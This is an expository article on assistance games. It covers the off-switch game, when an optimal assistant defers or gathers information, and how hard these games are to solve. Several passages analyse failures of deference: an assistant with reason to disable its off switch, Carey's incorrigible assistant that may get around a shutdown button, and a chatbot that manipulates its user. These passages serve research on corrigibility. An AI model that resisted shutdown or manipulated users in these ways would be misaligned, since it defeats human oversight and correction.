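# Solving assistance games: computational cost and what approximation does to deference and information gathering

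## What is an assistance game, and what is its solution supposed to guarantee?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and a machine assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Researchers use it to study how a machine could help someone whose wishes haven't been fully written down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard definition, and many papers still call it CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. The motivation is an old worry that a machine with a fixed objective may pursue it in ways its designer didn't intend. For example, if a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again.

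Researchers still use the model. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. It argues that the games account for the interactive side of helping and for uncertainty about the user's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a version in which the two players interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

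Much of the interest in assistance games comes from two safety properties that researchers attribute to the optimal solution: the assistant seeks information about the human's objective, and it lets the human correct or stop it. But finding the optimal solution takes so much computation that a practical assistant has to use an approximation. We need to know what the exact solution guarantees before we can judge how approximation affects these properties.

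### Planning when the goal is hidden

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice in a fully visible world. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state, and a reward. For a household assistant that makes hot drinks, the state includes whether the kettle has boiled and which cups are out. The actions are to fill, boil, pour and serve, and serving the drink the person wants earns a reward of 10. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, serving the right drink two steps from now counts as 8.1.

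Now suppose the person may want tea or coffee and the assistant has no record of which. It holds a belief, a probability distribution over the possibilities, which starts at one half each. The person takes out the milk. In this kitchen someone who wants tea does that with probability 0.9, and someone who wants coffee with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of tea:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

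If the assistant can serve either drink right away, serving tea earns 7.5 in expectation, since the wrong drink earns nothing. Asking takes one step, after which serving the right drink earns a discounted reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The assistant should therefore ask, even though asking itself earns no reward. If its belief in tea were 0.95, serving tea right away would earn 9.5 in expectation, so it should serve tea without asking.

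### The definition of the game

An assistance game makes the person in the kitchen a second player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by a tuple with these parts:

- S, the set of world states, which both players see
- A^H and A^A, the actions open to the human and to the assistant
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^A), the probability of the next state s′ after state s and the two actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, where θ stays the same throughout play and only the human observes it
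- R(s, a^H, a^A; θ), a single reward function whose value both players receive
- P₀(s, θ), the prior distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn from the prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action, and then see what the other chose. The assistant's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

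A solution is an optimal joint policy, the pair of strategies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Finding it reduces to solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the full state. The solution is the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human's strategy, so a real pair may fall short of even the exact solution.

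### Paperclips, staples and the reason to teach

Because the human and the assistant share the same reward, the human benefits when the assistant understands θ, so she may give up some reward now to make θ clearer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a two-move game. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

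The assistant moves last and has nothing further to learn, so it should choose the option that is best for the average θ under its belief. Making 50 of each is worth 50 for any θ, while making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ). Making 50 of each is best when the average θ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

A human who behaves as if she were alone makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, two paperclips whenever it is above, and one of each only at exactly 0.5. An assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average value of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. At θ = 0.49, those staples are worth 45.9, while the mixed batch would have been worth 50. The human can get the assistant to make the mixed batch by making one of each herself, because the assistant then concludes that θ = 0.5. This lowers the value of her own two items by 0.02, from 1.02 to 1.00, and raises the value of the assistant's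 contribution by 4.1.

Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.554. In the optimal equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between these limits. Averaged over the prior, this raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, but the gain is enough to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best thing to show a learner.

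The same paper tests the idea on a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steers around a grid for the first half of the game, and the assistant then takes over from a random position. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the assistant had lower regret (reward lost relative to an assistant that knows θ) when an algorithm chose demonstrations for their teaching value than when the demonstrations simply maximised reward. The demonstrators were programs, so the result suggests how a human should demonstrate but doesn't show how people actually do it.

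### The off-switch game

The case for deference comes from a smaller model. A machine that takes its reward function for granted has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot collect the reward once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the reward removes that reason. Their assistant has one action available, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can act at once and earn U, switch itself off and earn 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which earns U, or presses the switch, which earns 0.

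A rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth max(U, 0) for each value of U, and E[max(U, 0)] on average. The best the assistant can do without her is to act if its expected U is positive and switch off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is the value of deferring:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The difference E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) cannot be negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, and so at least the larger of the two. The difference is positive if the belief gives positive probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0.

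Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4 and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human vetoes the action when U is −10. So Δ = 7 − 4 = 3, which is the expected loss the veto prevents (a 0.3 chance of losing 10).

Deferring helps the assistant only because the human's choice depends on U. If she allowed the action half the time regardless of its value, deferring would be worth 2, and the assistant would do better to act without deferring. Similarly, the assistant has no reason to preserve an off switch that is triggered by something unrelated to U, such as lightning.

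An assistant has less incentive to defer when it is more confident that its action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel. If the value of the booking is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60, booking outright has an expected value of 10 and deferring has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so the assistant still defers but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

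The first guarantee is that an optimal assistant gathers information whenever the discounted gain from better later choices exceeds the immediate loss from gathering it. The assistant therefore need not ask every question, as the tea example shows. The second guarantee, deference, is that in the off-switch game with a rational human, leaving the decision to her is never worse than acting or switching off based on the assistant's own belief, and is strictly better as long as the assistant believes the action could be either good or bad.

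An assistance game is meant to produce an assistant that shuts down whenever that is better for the human, but not necessarily one that obeys. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish such an assistant from one that shuts down when told to and keeps the human able to give the right instruction. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user instructs. The manipulated instruction still reveals what the user values, so the chatbot shuts down when it should by disobeying. Carey and Everitt prove that the optimal assistant shuts down whenever that is better for the human if, among other conditions, its observations reveal the human's values and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. They add that such assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

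### When a perfect solution still defers

An assistant can fail to defer even when it solves the assistance game exactly. Better algorithms will not fix these failures, because approximation did not cause them.

The theorem assumes the human is rational. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Her errors reduce the expected value of deferring by ε × E[|U|], so the assistant stops deferring once ε exceeds Δ / E[|U|]. This threshold is 3/10 in the example with U = ±10. In the second hotel case it is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, the figure Neth reports. The threshold falls as the assistant becomes more confident, and for any error rate above zero there is some belief at which the assistant overrides the human.

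Neth also distinguishes willingness to learn from willingness to defer, since an assistant can keep one without the other. At a 2% error rate, the hotel assistant would not hand over the decision, but it would not object to hearing the answer before choosing, though it would book whatever the answer was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a more forgiving kind of error in the off-switch paper. Their noisy human is Boltzmann-rational: she allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when much is. If the assistant's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

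Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. Uncertainty and a responsive human push Δ up; a strong prior opinion combined with frequent overruling pushes it down. Their illustration is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a matching result in a model where the assistant learns from stated preferences. With a rational human it always stays under supervision. With a boundedly rational one it can do so only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility explicitly, which a single point prediction does not.

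A correct prior is just as necessary. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) builds a game in which θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the assistant values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty assistant is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action under both values, so no instruction from the human can change its choice. When θ is 1, the result is a loss of 50. This happens in 5% of games, which is enough to make the human's expected payoff negative under any strategy. A shutdown option does not help if the assistant decides whether to use it, but a hard-coded shutdown rule raises the expected value to 0.9, at least until the assistant finds a way around the states in which the shutdown button works.

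Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of the correct Bayesian belief. An assistant more uncertain than that defers more readily but helps less, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible.

Deference also requires the assistant to remain uncertain, which leads to the best-known objection to the approach. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an uncertain assistant could instead avoid shutdown, learn what it can about the human's objective by watching her, and then act on what it has learned. The off-switch game leaves this option out. Once the assistant has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. In the example with U = ±10, an assistant that could disable the switch and then learn U without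 any loss would expect 7, exactly what deferring to a faultless human is worth. If the human makes any errors, disabling the switch is worth more than deferring. The off-switch paper acknowledges as a limitation that pressing the switch is the only source of information in its model.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both founding papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated the point in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that "keep observing" is an action the assistant should propose to the human, unless it is certain of her answer or the action is guaranteed harmless. He added that disaster requires a prior that gives the true objective zero probability. Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it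 is certain. He also argued that, for any prior anyone can now write down, the average over the objectives the assistant still considers possible would be far from what humans value. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought the central disagreement was whether the assistant can end up with a wrong model of the human's objective that can't be corrected.

That reading seems right, and it makes the objection more closely related to Carey's than it first appears. An assistant that has learned everything does what the human wants if its prior is sound, so little is lost when it stops deferring. But if the prior is unsound, deference fades just when it is needed. Making the assistant uncertain about the objective therefore doesn't remove the need to get the prior right.

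The last main condition is that the human knows everything the assistant knows, as in the original game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the human perfectly rational. In its File Deletion Game, the human knows which of two operating system versions she runs, and the assistant knows whether a piece of code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

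| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human learns nothing about the code. Her best rule is to refuse to run the code on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. This gives the pair an expected payoff of 1. The unique optimal joint policy is worth 7/4. The human follows the same rule, but the assistant defers only on modern code. It runs legacy code without asking, so it bypasses a rational human half the time.

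Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, and that never deferring is optimal if the human's add nothing to the assistant's. Between these extremes, the results can be counterintuitive. In a variant with three system versions, telling the human her exact version raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the assistant defer less. Full deference becomes optimal again if the assistant can report everything it sees, but widening the communication channel slightly, without allowing a full report, can reduce deference. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

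These results also assume that asking the human is free and that the game lasts one round. Neth points out that the analogy between deference and the value of information relies on an assistant that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, which makes it at least as hard as the travelling salesperson problem, so a real assistant has reason to doubt that it will always do it. An assistant with any such doubt can sometimes rationally turn down free information.

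## How does a two-player game become a planning problem for one agent?

An optimal joint policy has a strategy for each of two players who know different things, but the standard methods of planning under uncertainty are built for a single agent. One way to apply those methods to an assistance game is to imagine a planner who chooses both strategies at once, which gives the best pair. The other is to take the human's behaviour as given and work out only what the assistant should do.

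### Planning with a belief, alone and with a partner

A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation z, given the new state and the last action. The agent never sees the state x itself. It keeps a belief b and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action a and observation z:

b′(x′) ∝ O(z | x′, a) Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x).

Here T gives the transition probabilities, O gives the observation probabilities, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The belief captures everything about the past that matters for the future, so the agent can plan as if the belief were the state. The value of the best plan satisfies

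V(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + γ Σ_z P(z | b, a) V(b′) },

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward. An MDP has the same kind of equation, but a POMDP has far more cases to cover. A belief over ten goals is a list of ten probabilities, and there are infinitely many such lists.

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several agents who share a reward but make separate observations. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) gives the example of two devices that transmit over one channel. Each device knows whether it has a packet waiting but not whether the other does, and if both transmit at once, both transmissions fail. An assistance game looks like a Dec-POMDP with two agents. Both agents see the world and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ.

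The equation for a single agent doesn't carry over directly. In the tea example, the assistant reached a belief of 0.75 because it knew how often tea drinkers and coffee drinkers take out the milk. If the human chooses her actions with the assistant in mind, those frequencies depend on what she expects it to conclude, and its conclusions depend on the frequencies. Mahajan and Mannan explain that, in general, an agent's expected future reward depends on the other agents' strategies, so a belief about the world alone isn't enough to plan with.

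One way around this is to fix one player's strategy, find the other player's best reply, improve the first strategy against that reply, and repeat until neither player can gain by changing alone. But the resulting pair of strategies can be arbitrarily worse than the best pair.

A small kitchen game shows how the players get stuck. The human wants tea or coffee with equal probability. She either takes out the milk or leaves it, and then the assistant serves one of the drinks. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Taking out the milk is worth 4 if she wants tea and −4 if she wants coffee, because the milk then goes warm for no reason. For now there is no discounting, and the assistant cannot ask which drink she wants.

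Suppose the human takes out the milk only when she wants coffee, and the assistant interprets it that way. She always gets the right drink, and the expected total is 10 − 2 = 8. If she took out the milk when she wanted tea, she would gain 4 from the milk but lose 10 by getting coffee. The assistant also can't gain by changing only its own interpretation. But if both switched to the opposite convention, the expected total would be 12.

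### The coordinator

In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) avoid this problem by planning from what the agents know in common. In their smallest example, two agents each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses a bit as its action. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits an agent might see, so each agent has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare.

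A coordinator who sees only the shared bit could tell each agent how to use its private bit. The coordinator can give each agent one of four instructions, so there are 16 possible pairs. It can solve the problem separately for each value of the shared bit, which takes 32 comparisons instead of 256.

For a game with many steps, the construction goes as follows:

1. Separate what all the agents know from what each knows privately. The coordinator sees only the common part.
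2. At each step, let the coordinator give every agent a prescription, which is a function from the agent's private information to an action. The agents simply follow their prescriptions.
3. Treat the coordinator as the only decision-maker. Its hidden state is the state of the world plus everyone's private information, its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are whatever becomes common knowledge after the agents act. This is a POMDP.
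4. Solve the POMDP to find the best prescriptions for each of the coordinator's beliefs.
5. Translate the prescriptions back into strategies for the agents. Every set of strategies in the original problem has a matching coordinator strategy with the same value, and vice versa, so the solution is optimal for the original problem too.

The coordinator doesn't have to exist. It uses only common knowledge, so each agent can do the coordinator's calculations privately and arrive at the same prescriptions. This requires the common knowledge to accumulate, because if the agents forgot some of it, the coordinator could no longer update its belief in the usual way.

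In an assistance game, the assistant has no private information, so the coordinator knows exactly what the assistant knows and has the same belief about the human's goal, θ. The coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a decision rule, a table with one action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. Everyone sees that action, and the coordinator rules out every θ for which the table lists a different action.

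The kitchen game has four decision rules:

| Human's decision rule | Expected value of the milk | Belief in tea after she acts | Expected value of the drink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take out milk only for tea | 2 | 1 or 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Take out milk only for coffee | −2 | 1 or 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Always take out milk | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Never take out milk | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The coordinator compares complete rules, each paired with the assistant's best reply, so it finds the pair worth 12 instead of stopping at 8. The table also shows that the meaning of an action depends on the rule. Milk on the counter means tea under the first rule, coffee under the second and nothing under the third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call it a distinctive feature of assistance games that how the belief changes depends on the human's entire policy, including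 what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

### Why the hidden state stays small

In most Dec-POMDPs, private information accumulates. If an agent privately observes one of four values at each step, it has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories after ten steps. The coordinator has to treat each history as part of a different hidden state.

In an assistance game, the human learns θ at the start, θ never changes, and nothing else is private. The hidden state is therefore the pair (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem is that every assistance game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For any joint policy in the game, some policy in the POMDP has the same value. A kitchen with 100 world states and 10 goals has 1,000 hidden states, and this number doesn't grow with the length of the game.

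It follows that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's action depends only on those two things and θ itself. Neither player has to remember how the assistant came to its belief. Gathering information about θ can improve the assistant's later choices only by changing that belief.

The human must also track this belief. Suppose signalling her goal slightly reduces her reward, and nothing in the kitchen shows whether she has already done it. She should signal once and then stop, which requires her to know what the assistant has concluded. *AssistanceZero* assumes for simplicity that her policy depends only on the state and θ, and cites the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. But the policy in the 2016 result also depends on the assistant's belief, as it must in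 the signalling example.

### The price of using decision rules

The coordinator pays for its small set of hidden states with a very large set of actions. A decision rule can assign any of the human's actions to each goal, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules. Each can go with any of the assistant's actions, which gives the coordinator

|A^H|^|Θ| · |A^A|

actions at every step.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a human and an assistant who cook together. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, each player prepares bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The human has four actions and there are two recipes, so there are 4² = 16 decision rules. The coordinator pairs a decision rule with one of the assistant's four actions, which gives it 16 × 4 = 64 actions. In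 one of them, the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the assistant prepares bread.

With ten recipes, the coordinator has 4¹⁰ × 4 = 4,194,304 actions, and with twenty it has about 4.4 trillion. Each new goal adds only |S| hidden states but multiplies the number of coordinator actions by |A^H|.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the larger action set could keep the problem very hard, though still much easier than a general Dec-POMDP. Malik and colleagues point out that exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so this reduction works only for very small games unless the planner can avoid listing the decision rules, as their method does.

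### Fixing the human's behaviour

The second reduction starts with a model of the human, π^H(a^H | s, θ), which gives the probability that she takes action a^H in state s when her goal is θ. She then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and only the assistant has decisions to make. *AssistanceZero* calls the resulting problem an assistance POMDP and credits Shah and colleagues with the proof that solving it gives the best response to the modelled human.

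The hidden states are again the pairs (s, θ), but the actions are now just the assistant's own. Its observations are the new world state and the human's action, which occur with probability

P(s′, a^H | s, θ, a^A) = π^H(a^H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a^H, a^A).

With ten goals and four actions for each player, the planner now chooses among four actions at each step instead of more than four million.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied an earlier version in which the two players take turns. They describe it as a collection of MDPs that share the same states, with one MDP for each goal. The assistant is in one of them but can't see which. The human doesn't have to act optimally in any sense, so the model can include her habits and mistakes. The assistant usually has no accurate model of a new user, so Fern and colleagues have it learn her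 policy and how often she has each goal.

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods also fit this description. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that these methods do the belief-updating part of a best response and differ in the human policy they assume.

The game reduces directly to a planning problem for the assistant if the human's behaviour depends only on the state and her goal. If she also considers what the assistant will conclude from her actions, the probabilities of those actions change whenever the assistant changes its plan. Malik and colleagues explain that the assistant then has no fixed environment to plan in. Treating the human as part of the environment also leaves out her incentive to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this incentive as the key difference between their game and the earlier model.

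The tea example was a small assistance POMDP, with a human who takes out the milk with probability 0.9 for tea and 0.3 for coffee. Suppose the same human plays the kitchen game and the assistant can again ask, which makes the right drink worth 9. When she takes out the milk, the assistant should ask, as before. It should also ask when she leaves the milk, because the probability of coffee is then 0.875 and serving coffee without asking is worth only 8.75. Her use of the milk adds 1.2 on average, so the best response to this human earns 10.2.

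The assistant from the best pair would do worse with her, earning only 9.2, because it treats milk as proof that she wants tea and no milk as proof that she wants coffee, so it never asks. The exact solution for the pair therefore gathers too little information if the human doesn't follow her half.

### What each reduction assumes

A designer can connect the two reductions by finding a best response for each player in turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their theorem helps to justify this approximate method, but it can still stop at the kitchen convention worth 8.

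Both reductions need a prior over goals. The coordinator's solution requires the players to share that prior, because the human has to work out what the assistant will believe after each of her actions. They must also agree on their strategies before she learns θ. The assistance POMDP doesn't require the players to agree on strategies or the human to know the prior, but its solution depends on the accuracy of the human model.

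In their basic forms, both also assume that the players can see the world and that θ stays fixed. If the assistant has private observations, as in the File Deletion Game, the coordinator must give it a rule too, and those observations become part of the hidden state. An assistance POMDP can handle hidden parts of the world more simply, by adding them to what the assistant is already uncertain about, which makes the problem larger but doesn't change its form.

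If θ changes over time but its next value depends only on its current value and on what both players can see, the human gains nothing by remembering old values, and the hidden state is still (s, θ). It is a more serious problem if the human doesn't know θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who is still learning what she likes while she chooses repeatedly among several options. If the assistant can't see what she experiences, her private information grows during the game.

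The hardest assumption to meet is that the human and the robot agree on their strategies, since nobody can program the human's strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't count computing an optimal pair of strategies as solving the game, and they left the case of several optimal pairs for later work.

The kitchen game becomes such a case if taking out the milk doesn't itself change the payoff. The conventions "milk means tea" and "milk means coffee" are then both worth 10, so the coordinator's calculation gives the human and the assistant no reason to prefer either one. But if the human follows one convention and the assistant follows the other, she always gets the wrong drink and they earn nothing, which is worse than the 5 they would earn by guessing without a convention.

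Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that both players start from what the human would do if she were alone. If milk is useful for tea, she would take it out when she wanted tea, so "milk means tea" is the natural convention. They compare this to a Schelling focal point, a solution people choose without discussion because it stands out, such as meeting at noon. But if milk has no value either way, what she would do alone gives them no reason to choose one convention over the other.

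Ananthakrishnan and colleagues bound how far two players who learn over T rounds fall short of a target, which is about 63% of the reward of the best fixed joint policy. The bound grows roughly as T^(3/4) without a prior agreement, and roughly as T^(1/2) if the players first agree on a code that lets the human use her actions to tell the assistant which strategy to use. For 10,000 rounds these terms are 1,000 and 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Whether players can achieve the T^(1/2) rate without agreeing on a code is an open question.

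## How hard is it to compute the best assistant in the worst case?

Both reductions turn an assistance game into a POMDP, so how hard it is to find the best assistant depends on how hard POMDPs are to solve. Complexity theorists measure how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description, and they judge a family of problems by its hardest members. For planning, the description lists the states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The usual question is whether some policy earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps, where T is at most a fixed power of the description's length.

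### P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP

Four classes of problem matter here, and each contains the ones listed before it.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length, such as n² or n³.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all.
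- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Memory can be reused, so the algorithm may run for exponential time in a small space.
- NEXP is the exponential version of NP. The proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long, and so may the time needed to check it.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so it is among the hardest problems in the class. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from NEXP, but not that it differs from NP or even PSPACE.

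### Where the planning problems fall

An MDP is easy to solve by this standard. A planner can work backwards from the last step and compute the value of each state from the values one step later. In a kitchen with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that takes at most 20 × 100 × 4 × 100 = 800,000 multiplications.

Hiding part of the state makes planning much harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that MDPs are complete for P, while POMDPs with a finite horizon are PSPACE-complete. In a POMDP, the agent's choice can depend on everything it has observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. The planner can evaluate these histories one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it needs little space but may need exponential time. Mundhenk (2000), in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, found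 that considering only policies with a short description lowers the complexity class, but it is still above NP.

Even this branch-by-branch search fails when several agents see different things. Each agent must act the same way in histories it can't tell apart, so the planner can't evaluate those histories separately. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, even with two agents. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a huge square grid can be tiled under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Two squares are picked at random, and each agent learns the position of one of them, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the agents lose a point if the two tiles break the rules. They can be sure of losing nothing only if their strategies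 encode a complete valid tiling. If each side of the grid has 2²⁰ squares, picking the two positions takes 80 steps, but a strategy has to cover about 1.1 trillion squares.

The problem is even harder with an infinite horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value, even with discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. Discounting makes a close approximation computable, though, because a planner can ignore the distant future. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total.

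### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding a policy guaranteed to be close to the best is, for POMDPs in general, no easier than finding the best one. For finite-horizon POMDPs with non-negative rewards, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best value to within a fixed fraction ε < 1 of that value only if P = PSPACE. This holds even for ε = 0.99, which allows the estimate to be off by 99%. Allowing a fixed margin of error doesn't help either, since multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes a margin of 1 a thousand times smaller relative to the rewards.

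The proof starts with a game in which a player and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the player tries to make the formula true. An earlier theorem supplies formulas for which the best player wins either almost always or almost never, and telling these two cases apart is PSPACE-hard. A POMDP of reasonable size can't store every variable's value, so the player has to state the values again while the process checks the formula. The process secretly stores the value of one randomly chosen variable, and a player who contradicts it forfeits all later rewards. Over many repetitions, the player no longer gains by cheating, and the best achievable expected reward differs greatly between the two kinds of formula. Any algorithm that approximates this reward closely enough to tell them apart would solve a PSPACE-complete problem.

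Two further results in the paper are more severe. If the agent's action may depend only on its latest observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy at least as good as the average of all such policies, unless P = NP. If the aim is the highest average reward over an infinite horizon, no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee an approximation, because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether an arbitrary computer program halts, which no algorithm can do.

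These hardness results don't automatically apply to assistance games, which are a special kind of POMDP. In an assistance game the hidden part, θ, never changes, whereas the examples used to prove that approximation is hard draw a new secret in every repetition. Special cases are often easier than the general problem, so showing that the assistant's problem is hard requires a separate proof.

### Why a fixed hidden goal is still hard

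Fern and colleagues call their turn-taking version of the assistance POMDP a hidden-goal MDP, and they let its transition probabilities as well as its rewards depend on the goal. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) had already proved that solving a hidden-goal MDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a perfectly predictable effect. They believed theirs was the first formal study of how hard optimal assistance is.

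The problem belongs to PSPACE because it is a POMDP. To show that it is as hard as anything in PSPACE, the proof uses quantified Boolean formulas. A simple one states that for every value of x there is a value of y that makes a list of clauses true, where each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". Longer formulas alternate between "for every" and "there is" many times, and deciding whether they are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The proof turns a formula into an assistance problem as follows:

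1. Each clause becomes a goal. The human has one of them, chosen uniformly at random, and the assistant doesn't know which.
2. The players set the variables in order. The human sets each "for every" variable to 0 or 1 at random, regardless of her goal, and the assistant sets each "there is" variable.
3. The world state records which variable comes next and whether the human's clause is already true.
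4. At the end, the players earn 1 if her clause is true and 0 if it isn't.

Take the formula "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)". The human has one of two goals, she sets x, and then the assistant sets y. The rewards are:

| x, set by the human | y, set by the assistant | Reward if her goal is "x or y" | Reward if her goal is "not x or not y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
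| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

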